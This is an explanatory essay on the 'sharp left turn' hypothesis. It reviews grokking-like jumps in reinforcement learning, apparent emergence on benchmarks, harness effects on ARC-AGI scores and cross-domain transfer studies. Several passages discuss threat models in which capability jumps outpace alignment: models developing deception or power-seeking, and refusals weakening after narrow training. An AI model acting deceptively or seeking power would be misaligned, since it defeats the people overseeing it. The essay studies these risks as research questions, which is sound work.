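A language model is a better candidate for a broad jump than a network trained on a single table, which has no other abilities that a new skill could improve. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (September 2025), Sun, Cao and colleagues reported a grokking-like leap in Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small language model with about four billion weights. They used DELTA, a benchmark of programming problems that they had divided into families.

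The jump came on puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape each one carries. Sun and colleagues invented a new programming language for the factories and wrote new puzzles, so the model couldn't have seen either before. In the HAS family of puzzles, the factory must accept a robot if a given sequence, such as blue, red, red, red, appears anywhere on its tape. This family had 742 training puzzles and 100 test puzzles. Before training, the model made 128 attempts at each test puzzle and solved none, a score of 0 per cent at pass@128.

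Sun and colleagues trained the model by reinforcement learning, in which it makes several attempts at a puzzle and training strengthens whatever led to the better-rewarded ones. At first they rewarded only programs that passed every test. This failed because when no attempt earns a reward, training has nothing to strengthen. They then gave partial credit for the share of tests that a program passed. The model improved for about 100 steps and levelled off, with fully correct programs still under 1 per cent. But partial credit had improved it enough to succeed occasionally, so they went back to the all-or-nothing reward. The model stayed below 1 per cent for about 450 more steps, then jumped and soon solved nearly 100 per cent of the puzzles.

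Sun and colleagues reproduce two answers that illustrate what changed. Before training, the model wrote a program that looked for blue, red, red, red only at the start of the tape and rejected the robot at the first wrong colour. After training, its program went back to an earlier stage of the search whenever a partial match failed, so it could find the sequence anywhere on the tape.

Sun and colleagues regard this as the discovery of a new strategy, and argue against researchers who think reinforcement learning only sharpens abilities a model already has. But the untrained model's answer already proposed treating the factory as a finite-state machine, the standard approach to such problems, though it built the machine incorrectly. A score of zero also doesn't prove that the model could never succeed. If it succeeded once in 10,000 attempts on average, it would still have about a 28 per cent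 chance of failing all 12,800 attempts. Training clearly made a huge difference, but it may have worked partly by drawing out abilities the model already had.

Sun and colleagues saw the same leap in another Manufactoria family, in a set of physics problems and in Nemotron-14B, a larger model. But on a harder family in which the factory has to add colours to the front of the tape, partial credit didn't help, and the model never produced a fully correct program.

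Sun and colleagues tested how well a new skill generalises in a separate experiment on the physics problems, so the results don't describe the model that had mastered the coloured-tape task. Each problem asks for a program that computes where a ball will be at a given time as it bounces around inside a polygon. They trained the model on 6,000 basic problems from six families, including rotating containers, moving containers and several balls at once. Its score on these problems jumped to about 70 per cent at around step 200. They then tested it on problems that differed from the training set in the following ways.

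| Test | What was new | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Only the particular problems | 70–85% |
| Exploratory | Greater difficulty, such as faster balls and tighter containers | Easy 50–75%, medium 15–50%, hard under 10% |
| Compositional | Two trained features together, such as a container that both rotates and moves | 60–70%, from almost none |
| Transformative | Special starting conditions that make the ball repeat the same path | Almost none |

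The compositional result is the most impressive, because the model handled combinations it had never practised. Sun and colleagues suggest that programming makes this unusually easy, since a program can merge code for rotation with code for movement. Earlier tests of the same kind in mathematics produced much weaker results. The transformative failures suggest that the model hadn't learnt to simulate bouncing in general, because a complete simulator would handle repeating paths too.

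Another experiment tested transfer between families of Manufactoria puzzles. Two copies of the model began with the same basic puzzles. One then practised recognising tapes that fit a pattern, and the other practised reading the colours as binary numbers and comparing them with a threshold. The two kinds of puzzle were about equally hard. When both copies later trained on HAS, the first mastered it and the second stayed at a low score. HAS is also about finding patterns, and Sun and colleagues conclude that preparation has to share the structure of the target task. Even the successful copy needed training on HAS, so its earlier practice only gave it a head start in learning the new puzzles.

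All of these tests involve writing programs. DELTA also includes database queries and formal proofs, but Sun and colleagues did not use those to test transfer. They tested nothing as far from programming as reading a contract or persuading a customer.

### Practice at forecasting

Such small experiments are useful mainly because researchers can repeat them. Power and colleagues used a network with about 400,000 weights, and anyone with a single graphics processor can reproduce their runs quickly. DELTA takes more computing power, at about three days on 16 high-end processors for every 1,000 steps. But in both cases, unlike with a real sharp left turn, researchers can rerun the jump, remove a component to see whether the jump still happens, and look back at what preceded it.

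In a 2022 essay on the Alignment Forum, *We may be able to see sharp left turns coming*, Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda argue that jumps may be predictable. They point to tasks on which larger language models suddenly became accurate, although the probability they gave the correct answer had been rising smoothly. Suppose three successive models give the correct answer a probability of 0.1, 1 and 10 per cent, but always give some wrong answer a higher one. All three score zero, yet the probability rises tenfold from each model to the next. Perez and Nanda hope to track deception and power-seeking in the same way, and to test remedies before models are capable of either. They limit the claim to whether a behaviour will eventually appear, not when.

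Researchers could test this by comparing tasks on which accuracy later jumped with tasks on which it never did. If the probability of a correct answer rises smoothly on both, the rise gives no useful warning of a jump. There may also be no early signal at all. One reader of the essay objected that a chimpanzee's chance of inventing algebra is practically zero, so measuring it would have given no hint that a closely related species would invent it.

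Measurements inside a network could reveal progress that its answers don't show, as the progress measures for grokking do. But Nanda and colleagues found those measures by reverse-engineering a fully trained network, and the key frequencies differ between training runs. Naidu and colleagues knew to look for a carry because it is a standard step in addition. No one has a comparable list of the intermediate steps in deceiving an operator, and a sudden change in that ability might involve many circuits instead of one.

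*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) offers a more practical method. It found that fine-tuning models on a task, such as solving school mathematics problems, made the jump appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. It then used this shift to predict when larger models would be able to do the task without fine-tuning. However, the method requires knowing which task to fine-tune on, and in Soares's scenario nobody may have thought to test some of the dangerous tasks.

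### Which claims can such a jump inform?

These experiments are most relevant to Claim 3, that humans won't be able to step in. Developers who watch only test scores could miss an ability while it is forming, and better instruments might give them more time. Neither point depends on how broad the ability is, so a small network is a reasonable place to develop the instruments, though it remains open whether they would work on a general ability.

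The evidence for Claim 1b, that the transition is discrete, is more limited. Grokking is an example of gradual internal change producing a sudden change in behaviour, and in principle this could happen to a general ability too. But a large model might learn thousands of skills this way at different times, and its average score would then rise smoothly. A jump in one skill therefore doesn't settle Claim 1b, and it doesn't settle Claim 1a either, because it tests only a single domain.

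DELTA provides a little evidence about Claim 1, that capabilities generalise far. The gains faded as the problems got harder and disappeared when the problems needed a different kind of solution, which is roughly what Pope would expect if the range of generalisation depends on training data. But Yudkowsky could reply that a model with four billion weights is too weak to have a general core, and DELTA can't rule this out. DELTA also tested transfer only among programming puzzles, so it couldn't have detected gains in law or biology.

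A test of Claim 2, that alignment techniques stop working, requires a system that was aligned before the jump. A network that only does modular addition has no alignment to lose. It has no operators or instructions, so it can't deceive or disobey anyone. A researcher could train it to output a "stop" symbol whenever the first number is 13, then check whether it still did so after grokking. But "stop" would be another entry in the addition table, so if the network lost it, the researcher would learn how networks store exceptions rather than whether alignment techniques fail.

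Qwen3-4B-Instruct is a more suitable subject, because developers have already trained it to follow instructions. A researcher could measure how often it refuses harmful requests before and after it masters coloured tape. Any drop might just be damage from hundreds of steps of narrow training, like the damage Wang, Bau and Wallace found in other fine-tuned models. The 450 steps before the leap would be a useful comparison, because the model was training but hardly ever succeeding. If refusals declined steadily over those steps, the training would be the likely cause, whereas a sudden drop at the leap would suggest that the new skill was responsible. Even a sudden drop wouldn't test Claim 2, because learning to sort coloured tape doesn't enable a model to act in any domain that its alignment training left out.

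## What does a sudden jump on one benchmark show?

Modular addition and coloured-tape puzzles each test a single skill. Benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks that developers use to compare AI models, often test many. A sudden rise on a benchmark has at least four possible causes, and several can operate at once, so the rise may not be the broad gain that Claim 1 requires, even if it looks like one.

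| Cause | What happened | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| The metric | The model improved gradually, but the scoring rule hid the early progress | Rescore the same answers with partial credit |
| Training for the test | Developers gave the newer model more practice at this kind of question | Give every model the same practice first, or ask the same questions in another format |
| Scaffolding | The software around the model improved | Run both models in the same software |
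| A real gain | The model can do something that earlier models couldn't | Use tasks that neither the model nor its developers have seen, including tasks in other domains |

### The scoring rule

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They wrote that nobody could predict such an ability just by extrapolating from the smaller models. One of their examples was a test of modular arithmetic. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) recounts that small models seemed unable to do it at all, and then accuracy suddenly began to rise in models trained with more than 10²² calculations.

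Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that the scoring method alone can produce a sudden jump. A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word or a few digits. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns a point only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

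| Accuracy per token | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

The model in the last row gets individual tokens right only slightly more often than the one in the second, but it solves more than twice as many problems. Longer answers make the rise later and steeper. With 100 tokens, an accuracy of 0.95 per token gives fewer than 1 correct answer in 100, and 0.99 gives about 37. Tests with few questions make the jump look sharper. A model that gets half its tokens right will produce about one correct ten-token answer in 1,000, so it will probably score zero on a test of 100 questions. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that tokens in a real answer aren't independent, but the curves they calculate by assuming independence look much like the published ones.

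"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the choice of metric can make a skill seem to appear suddenly, using GPT-3 family models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When only fully correct answers counted, the skill seemed to appear suddenly in the larger models for answers of four or five digits. Counting the wrong tokens in the same answers instead showed performance improving smoothly with model size. With more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance.

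On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match with the target answer. The other gives credit on a multiple-choice question only if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option. Schaeffer and colleagues also created a jump on purpose. They took small networks whose reconstructions of pictures improved steadily with size, and counted a picture as a success only if the error fell below a chosen cut-off. Under that rule, an "ability" to reconstruct pictures appeared abruptly.

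Stanford's AI institute, HAI, quotes Schaeffer as saying the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric. The paper is more cautious and says that some abilities might really appear abruptly.

When only a complete answer is useful, the threshold is real even if another metric improves smoothly. A bank transfer with nine of the ten digits of the account number right doesn't reach the right person, and a ten-step cyberattack that goes wrong at step nine usually fails. The Windows on Theory essay with the hurdle example makes this point about reasoning, where one mistake can ruin every step that follows. It adds that people may not know how to break a complex task into simpler parts until someone has solved it. Until then, researchers can't give partial credit, so they can't draw the smooth curve that would have predicted the jump.

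An experimenter studying the sharp left turn therefore needs to measure both partial credit, which is better for forecasting, and success on whole tasks, which is better for judging what a system could do to the world.

Strict scoring can create a false jump, but later work suggests that some jumps persist when the metric changes. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes a study by Du and colleagues of pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On certain tasks, an ability appeared once this loss fell below a threshold, whether or not the metric was continuous. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that training runs with different random starting points can split into two groups. If only some runs acquire an ability, averaging across runs can hide the jump in each successful run by making progress look gradual. *From Approximation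 to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether a claimed jump persists under other metrics and prompts and on separate subsets of the questions, because pooling easy and hard questions can also create an apparent threshold.

All of this concerns Claim 1b, and not how far an ability reaches.

### Practice at the test

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tested 56 language models on MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects, and GSM8K, which has school mathematics problems. On both, models trained with less than a certain amount of computing power did little better than guessing, and scores rose sharply above that amount. On MMLU, the sharp rise remained even with the Brier score, a continuous metric that Schaeffer and colleagues had recommended.

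Models from after November 2023 beat older ones trained with the same computing power by about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspected that the newer models had more practice at the kinds of task in these benchmarks. They call this training on the test task, and distinguish it from cheating by training on the test questions themselves. They then gave all 56 models the same practice, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 examples for mathematics. The gap shrank to half a point on each benchmark, which was not statistically significant.

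Practice also made the jump begin with less computing power. Among the older models, accuracy on MMLU began to rise at around 10²² training calculations. After 64,000 practice examples, it began to rise at about 6 × 10²⁰, which a model with 410 million weights could reach, rather than one with 6.9 billion. Performance also became more predictable, with a straight-line relationship to the logarithm of computing power explaining 95 per cent of the variation in accuracy, up from 63 per cent. The apparent emergence faded gradually as the models practised, without any change in the metric.

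Much of what the newer models had gained was skill at answering multiple-choice questions. When the researchers stopped listing the options and instead compared the probability the model assigned to each answer, the newer models' lead on MMLU almost disappeared. Old and new models had been level on two other benchmarks, one of grade-school questions and one of common sense, but the newer models led by 11 or 12 points once the researchers rewrote the questions as multiple choice. Smaller models are especially prone to choosing option A, which lowers their scores in every subject.

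Once a model learns to handle a format that many tests share, its scores in law, physics and medicine can all rise at once. A researcher who counted the subjects would report a general capability gain across dozens of domains, even though the model had acquired one narrow skill that all the tests required.

Giving every model the same practice is an imperfect test, however, because 600,000 mathematics examples may teach some mathematics as well as the format, which could erase a real difference between two models. Changing the test format avoids this problem because the model isn't trained between the two tests. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) used this approach on saved versions of one model from different points in its training. The model did well on analogies earlier in training when it only had to choose between possible answers than when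 it had to produce the answer itself. An experimenter who used only the harder format would have concluded that the ability appeared later than it did.

### Puzzles meant to resist practice

Chollet distinguishes skill at a task from efficiency at learning new tasks, and in 2019 he released a benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1, designed to reward that efficiency. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. One rule might be that every blue shape slides down until it touches something red. As *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains, each puzzle is unique, so memorised answers don't help.

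OpenAI's o3 model scored highly on ARC-AGI-1, but in May 2025 it scored only 3.0 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) hardly changes the format, keeping the coloured grids and still requiring only elementary knowledge, such as what counts as an object. But the new puzzles need more steps of reasoning, and took people about 300 seconds each instead of 30.

A score on the first version could also overstate a system's ability to reason. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, reports that most of that version's puzzles needed only one or two steps, that their rules had statistical regularities, and that a brute-force search could solve many of them with enough computing power.

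The same skill could produce a high score on one version of ARC and a very low score on the other, so the drop does not establish that o3 relied on a shortcut. ARC puzzles are all-or-nothing tasks, so the calculation for ten tokens applies to them as well. A system that gets each step of reasoning right 85 per cent of the time will solve 72 per cent of puzzles with two steps and about 4 per cent of puzzles with twenty. Whether or not o3 used a shortcut, whatever produced its first score was not enough to solve most of the harder puzzles in the same format, which are far closer to the originals than contract law or virology would be.

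Very small networks provide clearer evidence that a good ARC score doesn't require broad ability. *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) reports that the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which has 27 million weights, scored 40.3 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, higher than many commercial language models. Its successor, the Tiny Recursive Model, has 7 million weights, while the Qwen model in the DELTA experiments has more than 500 times as many. The Tiny Recursive Model scored 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

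The Tiny Recursive Model starts with a draft answer and numerical working notes. It updates the notes several times using the puzzle and the draft, then uses them to revise the draft, and repeats this up to 16 times. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) reports that later analyses credited the success of the earlier Hierarchical Reasoning Model largely to this kind of repetition rather than to its hierarchy. Repeated revision works well on grid puzzles, and perhaps on other problems, but a network trained only on grids can't read text.

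A network that can only solve grid puzzles scored 8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, while o3, which can also write software and discuss history, scored 3.0 per cent, although the two may not have faced exactly the same puzzles. A researcher who used the benchmark to rank systems by generality would rank the network above o3.

General-purpose models have since caught up. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 in 2026. By then ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmarks, had replaced the grids with games.

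### One model, two scores

In ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, a model plays small turn-based games without instructions, so it has to explore, discover the goal and work out how to reach it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the score for completing a level is the number of actions a skilled first-time human player needed, divided by the number the model needed, then squared.

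The squaring exaggerates late progress. If the human player needs 10 actions, a model that takes 100 scores 1 per cent, one that takes 50 scores 4 per cent, one that takes 20 scores 25 per cent, and one that takes 10 scores 100 per cent. A steady improvement in efficiency would therefore look like a sudden leap. This is probably not the whole explanation, however, because ARC Prize found that once a leading model has grasped how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

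Scores also depend on the harness, the software that shows the model the state of the game, passes on its moves and controls what information it can keep between turns. Some harnesses include a strategy that people wrote for a particular game, which can raise the score on that game without helping on others. With one such harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a game the harness was prepared for and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar one.

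Other harnesses contain nothing about the games and only let the model keep its own work. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent in the official harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes running it with settings that preserved its reasoning between moves and summarised old material instead of cutting it off. Sol then completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard. Its overall score was 38.3 per cent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. That is nearly five times 7.8, whereas OpenAI reported a tripling, so the two figures may not cover the same games. Chollet said that general-purpose settings open to every customer were fair, but that harnesses containing knowledge of the benchmark were not.

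OpenAI's later model GPT-6 Astra shows how large this effect can be. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, while the Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning and compresses long conversations.

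Those two scores come from different reasoning settings. With both at the maximum setting, the scores were 62.7 and 98.6 per cent, so the harness made a difference of about 36 points. With reasoning effort switched off, Astra still scored 96.7 per cent in the Provider Adapter. The better results also cost less, because the model didn't have to reconstruct work it had already done.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that news reports, including TNW's own launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8. Those two scores come from different harnesses as well as different models. When both models use the Standard harness, the gain from Sol to Astra is 55 points instead of 92, which is still too large to dismiss.

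More recently, Strands Agents, which develops harness software, claimed a score of 99.95 per cent for Claude Opus 5, whose official score is 30.16 per cent. This is the developer's own figure, but if it holds up, a model that scored less than half as high as Astra on the official test could match it after a change of software. The jump would be a case of elicitation, because neither model would have been trained any further.

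### Evidence of a real gain

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) notes that people who call a language model's capability emergent usually assume that it is new, general and independent of memorised data or other shortcuts. A single benchmark can rarely establish all of this, but researchers can test some of it by giving the model similar tasks that its developers have never seen.

Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, nearly four times Sol's record on the official harness, and ARC Prize credited stronger logical reasoning. But Anthropic developed the model after the format had become public, so it could have trained Opus 5 on similar games. On Witness, the engineer Guanghan Ning's private benchmark of interactive puzzles, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. It only tied with Kimi K3, a rival model, and Anthropic's Fable 5.

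On a Witness puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. On a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on that genre of puzzle, though the Witness results don't show what data Anthropic used. Better reasoning and targeted practice could both have contributed.

The evidence for a real gain is stronger for Astra. Using the Provider Adapter, it took fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96 per cent of levels. A program that tried moves at random would have needed many more actions. ARC Prize also found that Astra invented a compact notation for each game to record where objects were, how they interacted and what it planned to do next. It evidently learnt a good deal about each game from little experience, which is close to what Chollet set out to measure.

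It is unclear how far that ability extends. ARC Prize describes Astra as a step change but does not claim that it is artificial general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals. OpenAI reports that Sol had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics while it was scoring 7.8 per cent on games that ordinary people can finish. The harness explains part of this contrast, but one score can still be a poor guide to a model's other abilities. An October 2026 EconoTimes report notes that OpenAI gave no result for Astra on GDPval, a test of economically useful work.

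### When a single jump is worth following up

Testing a model thoroughly in many domains is slow and expensive, so researchers need a way to decide when to do it. A jump on one benchmark is a good reason to test widely if most of the jump remains after they rescore the answers, fix the harness and allow for practice. The task should also require a skill that other domains plausibly need. Discovering the rules of a new environment could help with operating unfamiliar software or finding a fault in a machine, whereas modular addition helps with very little.

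A jump caused by the harness may be worth following up too. Preserving a model's reasoning between turns could help with any long task, from debugging a program to planning a fraud. Developers who had checked the model's behaviour only in a harness that discarded its reasoning would need to check it again in the new harness.

A researcher could test Astra and Sol on two tasks that look nothing like a grid game, such as learning an invented bookkeeping system and running a simulated laboratory with altered chemical rules. Both models would have the same harness and instructions, and would get partial credit for progress. If Astra led only on ARC-AGI-3, its gain would look narrow. If it led on all three, a much wider set of tests would be worth running. Even then, this would not demonstrate cross-domain transfer, because OpenAI might have trained Astra separately on bookkeeping and chemistry.

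## Does training in one domain raise ability in others?

Outsiders can't find out what OpenAI trained Astra on, but with enough computing power they can train a model with public weights on one domain and test it on others. Several teams have done this since 2025. Their experiments are the most direct evidence so far about Claim 1, although the results differ on which domains help which.

### Training on answers that a program can check

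Most of these teams used reinforcement learning, as Sun and colleagues did with DELTA, and had a program mark each of the model's attempts right or wrong.

The usual algorithm, GRPO, scores each attempt against the others at the same problem. It subtracts the group's average reward from the attempt's reward, then divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the group's rewards vary. Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes all the text of the right attempts more probable and the text of the wrong ones less probable. The program doesn't grade individual steps, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a careful derivation.

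Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, assembled GURU, a collection of 92,000 checkable problems. For mathematics and logic, a program compares the model's final answer with a stored one. For code, a program runs the model's code against tests. For open-ended science questions, a small language model judges whether the answer agrees with the reference. Writing a checker for persuading a customer or negotiating a contract is much harder, and none of these experiments trained a model to do either.

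The main alternative is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce written solutions word by word.

### Training on mathematics alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 public models tuned for reasoning. Most of the models that were good at maths had not improved in other domains. But the models differed in size, data and training method, so Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment.

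They started from Qwen3-14B-Base, a model with 14 billion weights that had learnt from a large body of text but had not yet been through the training that turns a model into an assistant. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning on maths problems. Another copy learnt by supervised fine-tuning from correct solutions to maths problems, written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

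| Test | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| MATH500 (maths) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
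| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

Both copies became much better at maths. The copy that imitated solutions got worse at programming and far worse at following instructions, while the copy that learnt by reinforcement improved at least slightly on everything. Huan and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning had changed the model less than imitation had. The reinforcement-trained copy's internal activity stayed closer to the original's, and the words whose probability shifted most on maths problems were connectives such as "but" and "so". Part of the difference in results therefore reflects how much each method damages existing abilities, not how far a new skill spreads.

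Later experiments mostly show the same damage. Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, divided reasoning into five skills, including calculation, recalling facts and spotting errors. Supervised fine-tuning tended to raise one or two of these skills and push others below their starting level, whereas reinforcement learning kept the five skills more even. Neither method transferred much to tasks that need little reasoning. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), in which models learn to refute false mathematical statements, reports that gains on outside maths tests came from the reinforcement stage of training, not the imitation stage.

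Huan and colleagues summarise transfer in a single number, the Transferability Index. For each test, they calculate the gain relative to the starting score:

gain = (score after training − score before) ÷ score before

They average these gains over a group of tests, and compare the result with the average for maths:

Transferability Index = (average gain on the other tests ÷ average gain on the maths tests) × 100

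An index of 100 means the model improved as much in the other domains as in maths, in relative terms, and a negative index means it got worse in them. On the four tests that need little reasoning, including CoQA and IFEval, the copy trained with reinforcement learning scored 29.3 and the copy trained with supervised learning scored −41.2.

The formula makes a gain look larger when the starting score is low. It counts the reinforcement-learning copy's rise on ACPBench, a planning test, as a gain of 511 per cent, and its rise on GPQA as 35 per cent. Huan and colleagues give this copy an index of 79.6 for the four tests of reasoning outside maths. Applying their formula to their published scores gives about 84, which drops to 15 without ACPBench, so most of the apparent transfer comes from that one test.

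The ACPBench result is also suspicious. Huan and colleagues trained a third copy on solutions that Qwen3-32B had written without its extended thinking mode, and it scored 69.3. All three copies scored between 65 and 70 per cent despite quite different training, which suggests that the original model had been losing marks for something easy to fix, such as the form of its answers. The third copy improved least at maths, with its average rising only from 27.7 to 32.3, but it has the highest index for other reasoning, 741.5, because the formula divides by the gain in maths. The index is therefore informative only alongside the separate scores.

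In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger models transfer more. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights on more than 50,000 maths problems from GURU. The error rate in maths fell so smoothly that the early part of a training run could be used to predict the rest. The models also improved on maths tests outside the training set, from school problems to competition papers. Scores for programming and science stayed almost flat at every size. On Zebra Puzzles, which involve using clues to match people to nationalities and jobs, some of the larger models got worse, most clearly those with 14 billion weights. The experiment doesn't rule out broader transfer in models with more than 72 billion weights.

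### Domains that gain from almost any training

Training on maths alone can show only how maths training affects performance in other subjects. Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained separate copies of two Qwen2.5 models on each of GURU's six domains, using 3,000 problems per domain, and tested every copy on all six. The domains were maths, code, science, logic, questions about tables, and simulation, which here means predicting a piece of code's output without running it.

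The model improved at maths, code and science after training in other domains, but it improved little at logic, simulation and tables unless it trained on them directly. Even within maths and code, scores rose more on the easier tests than on the hard ones. On the hardest tasks, such as ARC-AGI, copies of the model trained in other domains improved only marginally or not at all. Cheng, Hao and colleagues picked the version of each copy with the best average score across the tests, which makes transfer look slightly better than it would if they had stopped training at a fixed point.

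They also trained a model with 7 billion weights on all six domains at full scale. It scored 39.4 out of 100 on Zebra Puzzles, while models of the same size that other teams had trained mainly on maths or science scored 1.0 or less.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, found a similar pattern in Qwen3-4B-Base. They trained one copy on 5,000 problems from each of four domains. The logic problems concern an island where each person either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver has to say who is who. The scores changed by the following numbers of percentage points:

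| Trained on | Maths (MATH500) | Science (GPQA) | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training on 5,000 logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars raised the model's maths score almost as much as training on 5,000 maths problems. The puzzles are unlikely to have taught it nearly as much maths as the maths problems did, so the model probably knew the maths already and began to use it after almost any practice at solving problems. By contrast, the logic score reached 97.7 per cent after training on logic, but no other training raised it above 33 per cent.

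*REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest gains between domains that look unrelated. Reasoning Gym is a library of more than 100 programs that generate problems and check the answers. Stojanovski and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on one category of problem and tested it on others. Training on games raised its algebra score by 21.8 percentage points, from 23.8 to 45.6 per cent, and its score on "cognition", a category of pattern-recognition tasks, by 13.1 points. Training on algorithms raised its algebra score by 29.1 points and its geometry score by 22.3. Scores on ARC-type grid puzzles fell slightly after training on either games or algebra.

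Stojanovski and colleagues suggest that games teach a model to satisfy several constraints at once, which also helps with algebra. But in a separate experiment, training on games raised the score on a game left out of training from 0 to only 3.3 per cent. A skill that hardly helps with another game seems unlikely to explain a 22-point gain in algebra. The games may have taught the model something more basic, such as how to set out its working and give an answer in the expected form.

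Two experiments from mid-2026 disagree about how well maths training transfers to other domains. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, found that training on tables raised simulation scores by 14.6 points, although simulation had hardly responded to training in other domains in the GURU experiments. Training on maths raised them by only 5.0 points, and maths was among the domains that transferred least. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy instead of a plain score, reports that maths was the best training domain for improving the others. It added 25.9 points on general reasoning, while training on database queries slightly lowered maths performance.

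### Why the findings differ

Yang, Liu and colleagues offer a way to think about transfer that makes such disagreements less surprising. Each training step moves the model's weights a little in the direction that reduces its error on the current problem. That direction is the gradient, or strictly its opposite. For a small step, the effect on another domain is roughly

change in error on domain B ≈ −(step size) × (gradient for A · gradient for B)

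The dot denotes the dot product, which is positive when two gradients point in similar directions, zero when they are at right angles and negative when they are opposed. So if tables and simulation need similar changes to the weights, training on tables improves simulation, and if they need opposite changes, it makes simulation worse. Yang, Liu and colleagues used this to shift training towards domains whose gradients agreed with those of the other domains. Average accuracy rose by up to 2.8 points more than with a method based only on how fast the model was learning each domain.

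The gradients depend on the weights a model already has, so a domain that helps one model may do nothing for another. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models on the same 48,000 maths problems: Qwen3-14B-Base, which Huan and colleagues had also used, and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. Both got better at maths, but on many tests outside maths, one model improved while the other got worse. A result from a single model therefore doesn't establish what maths training does in general, and most of the other experiments relied on Qwen models.

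Cheng, Hao and colleagues attribute their results to the data used in pretraining, the initial training on a huge body of text. The pretraining data for Qwen models included a great deal of maths, code and science, and probably far fewer logic grids. If so, further training in any domain could bring out ability in maths, code and science, but a model would have to learn logic grids more or less from scratch. This explanation also fits the results of Yang, Wang and colleagues. However, neither team controlled the pretraining data, so neither could compare two models that differed only in how much maths that data contained.

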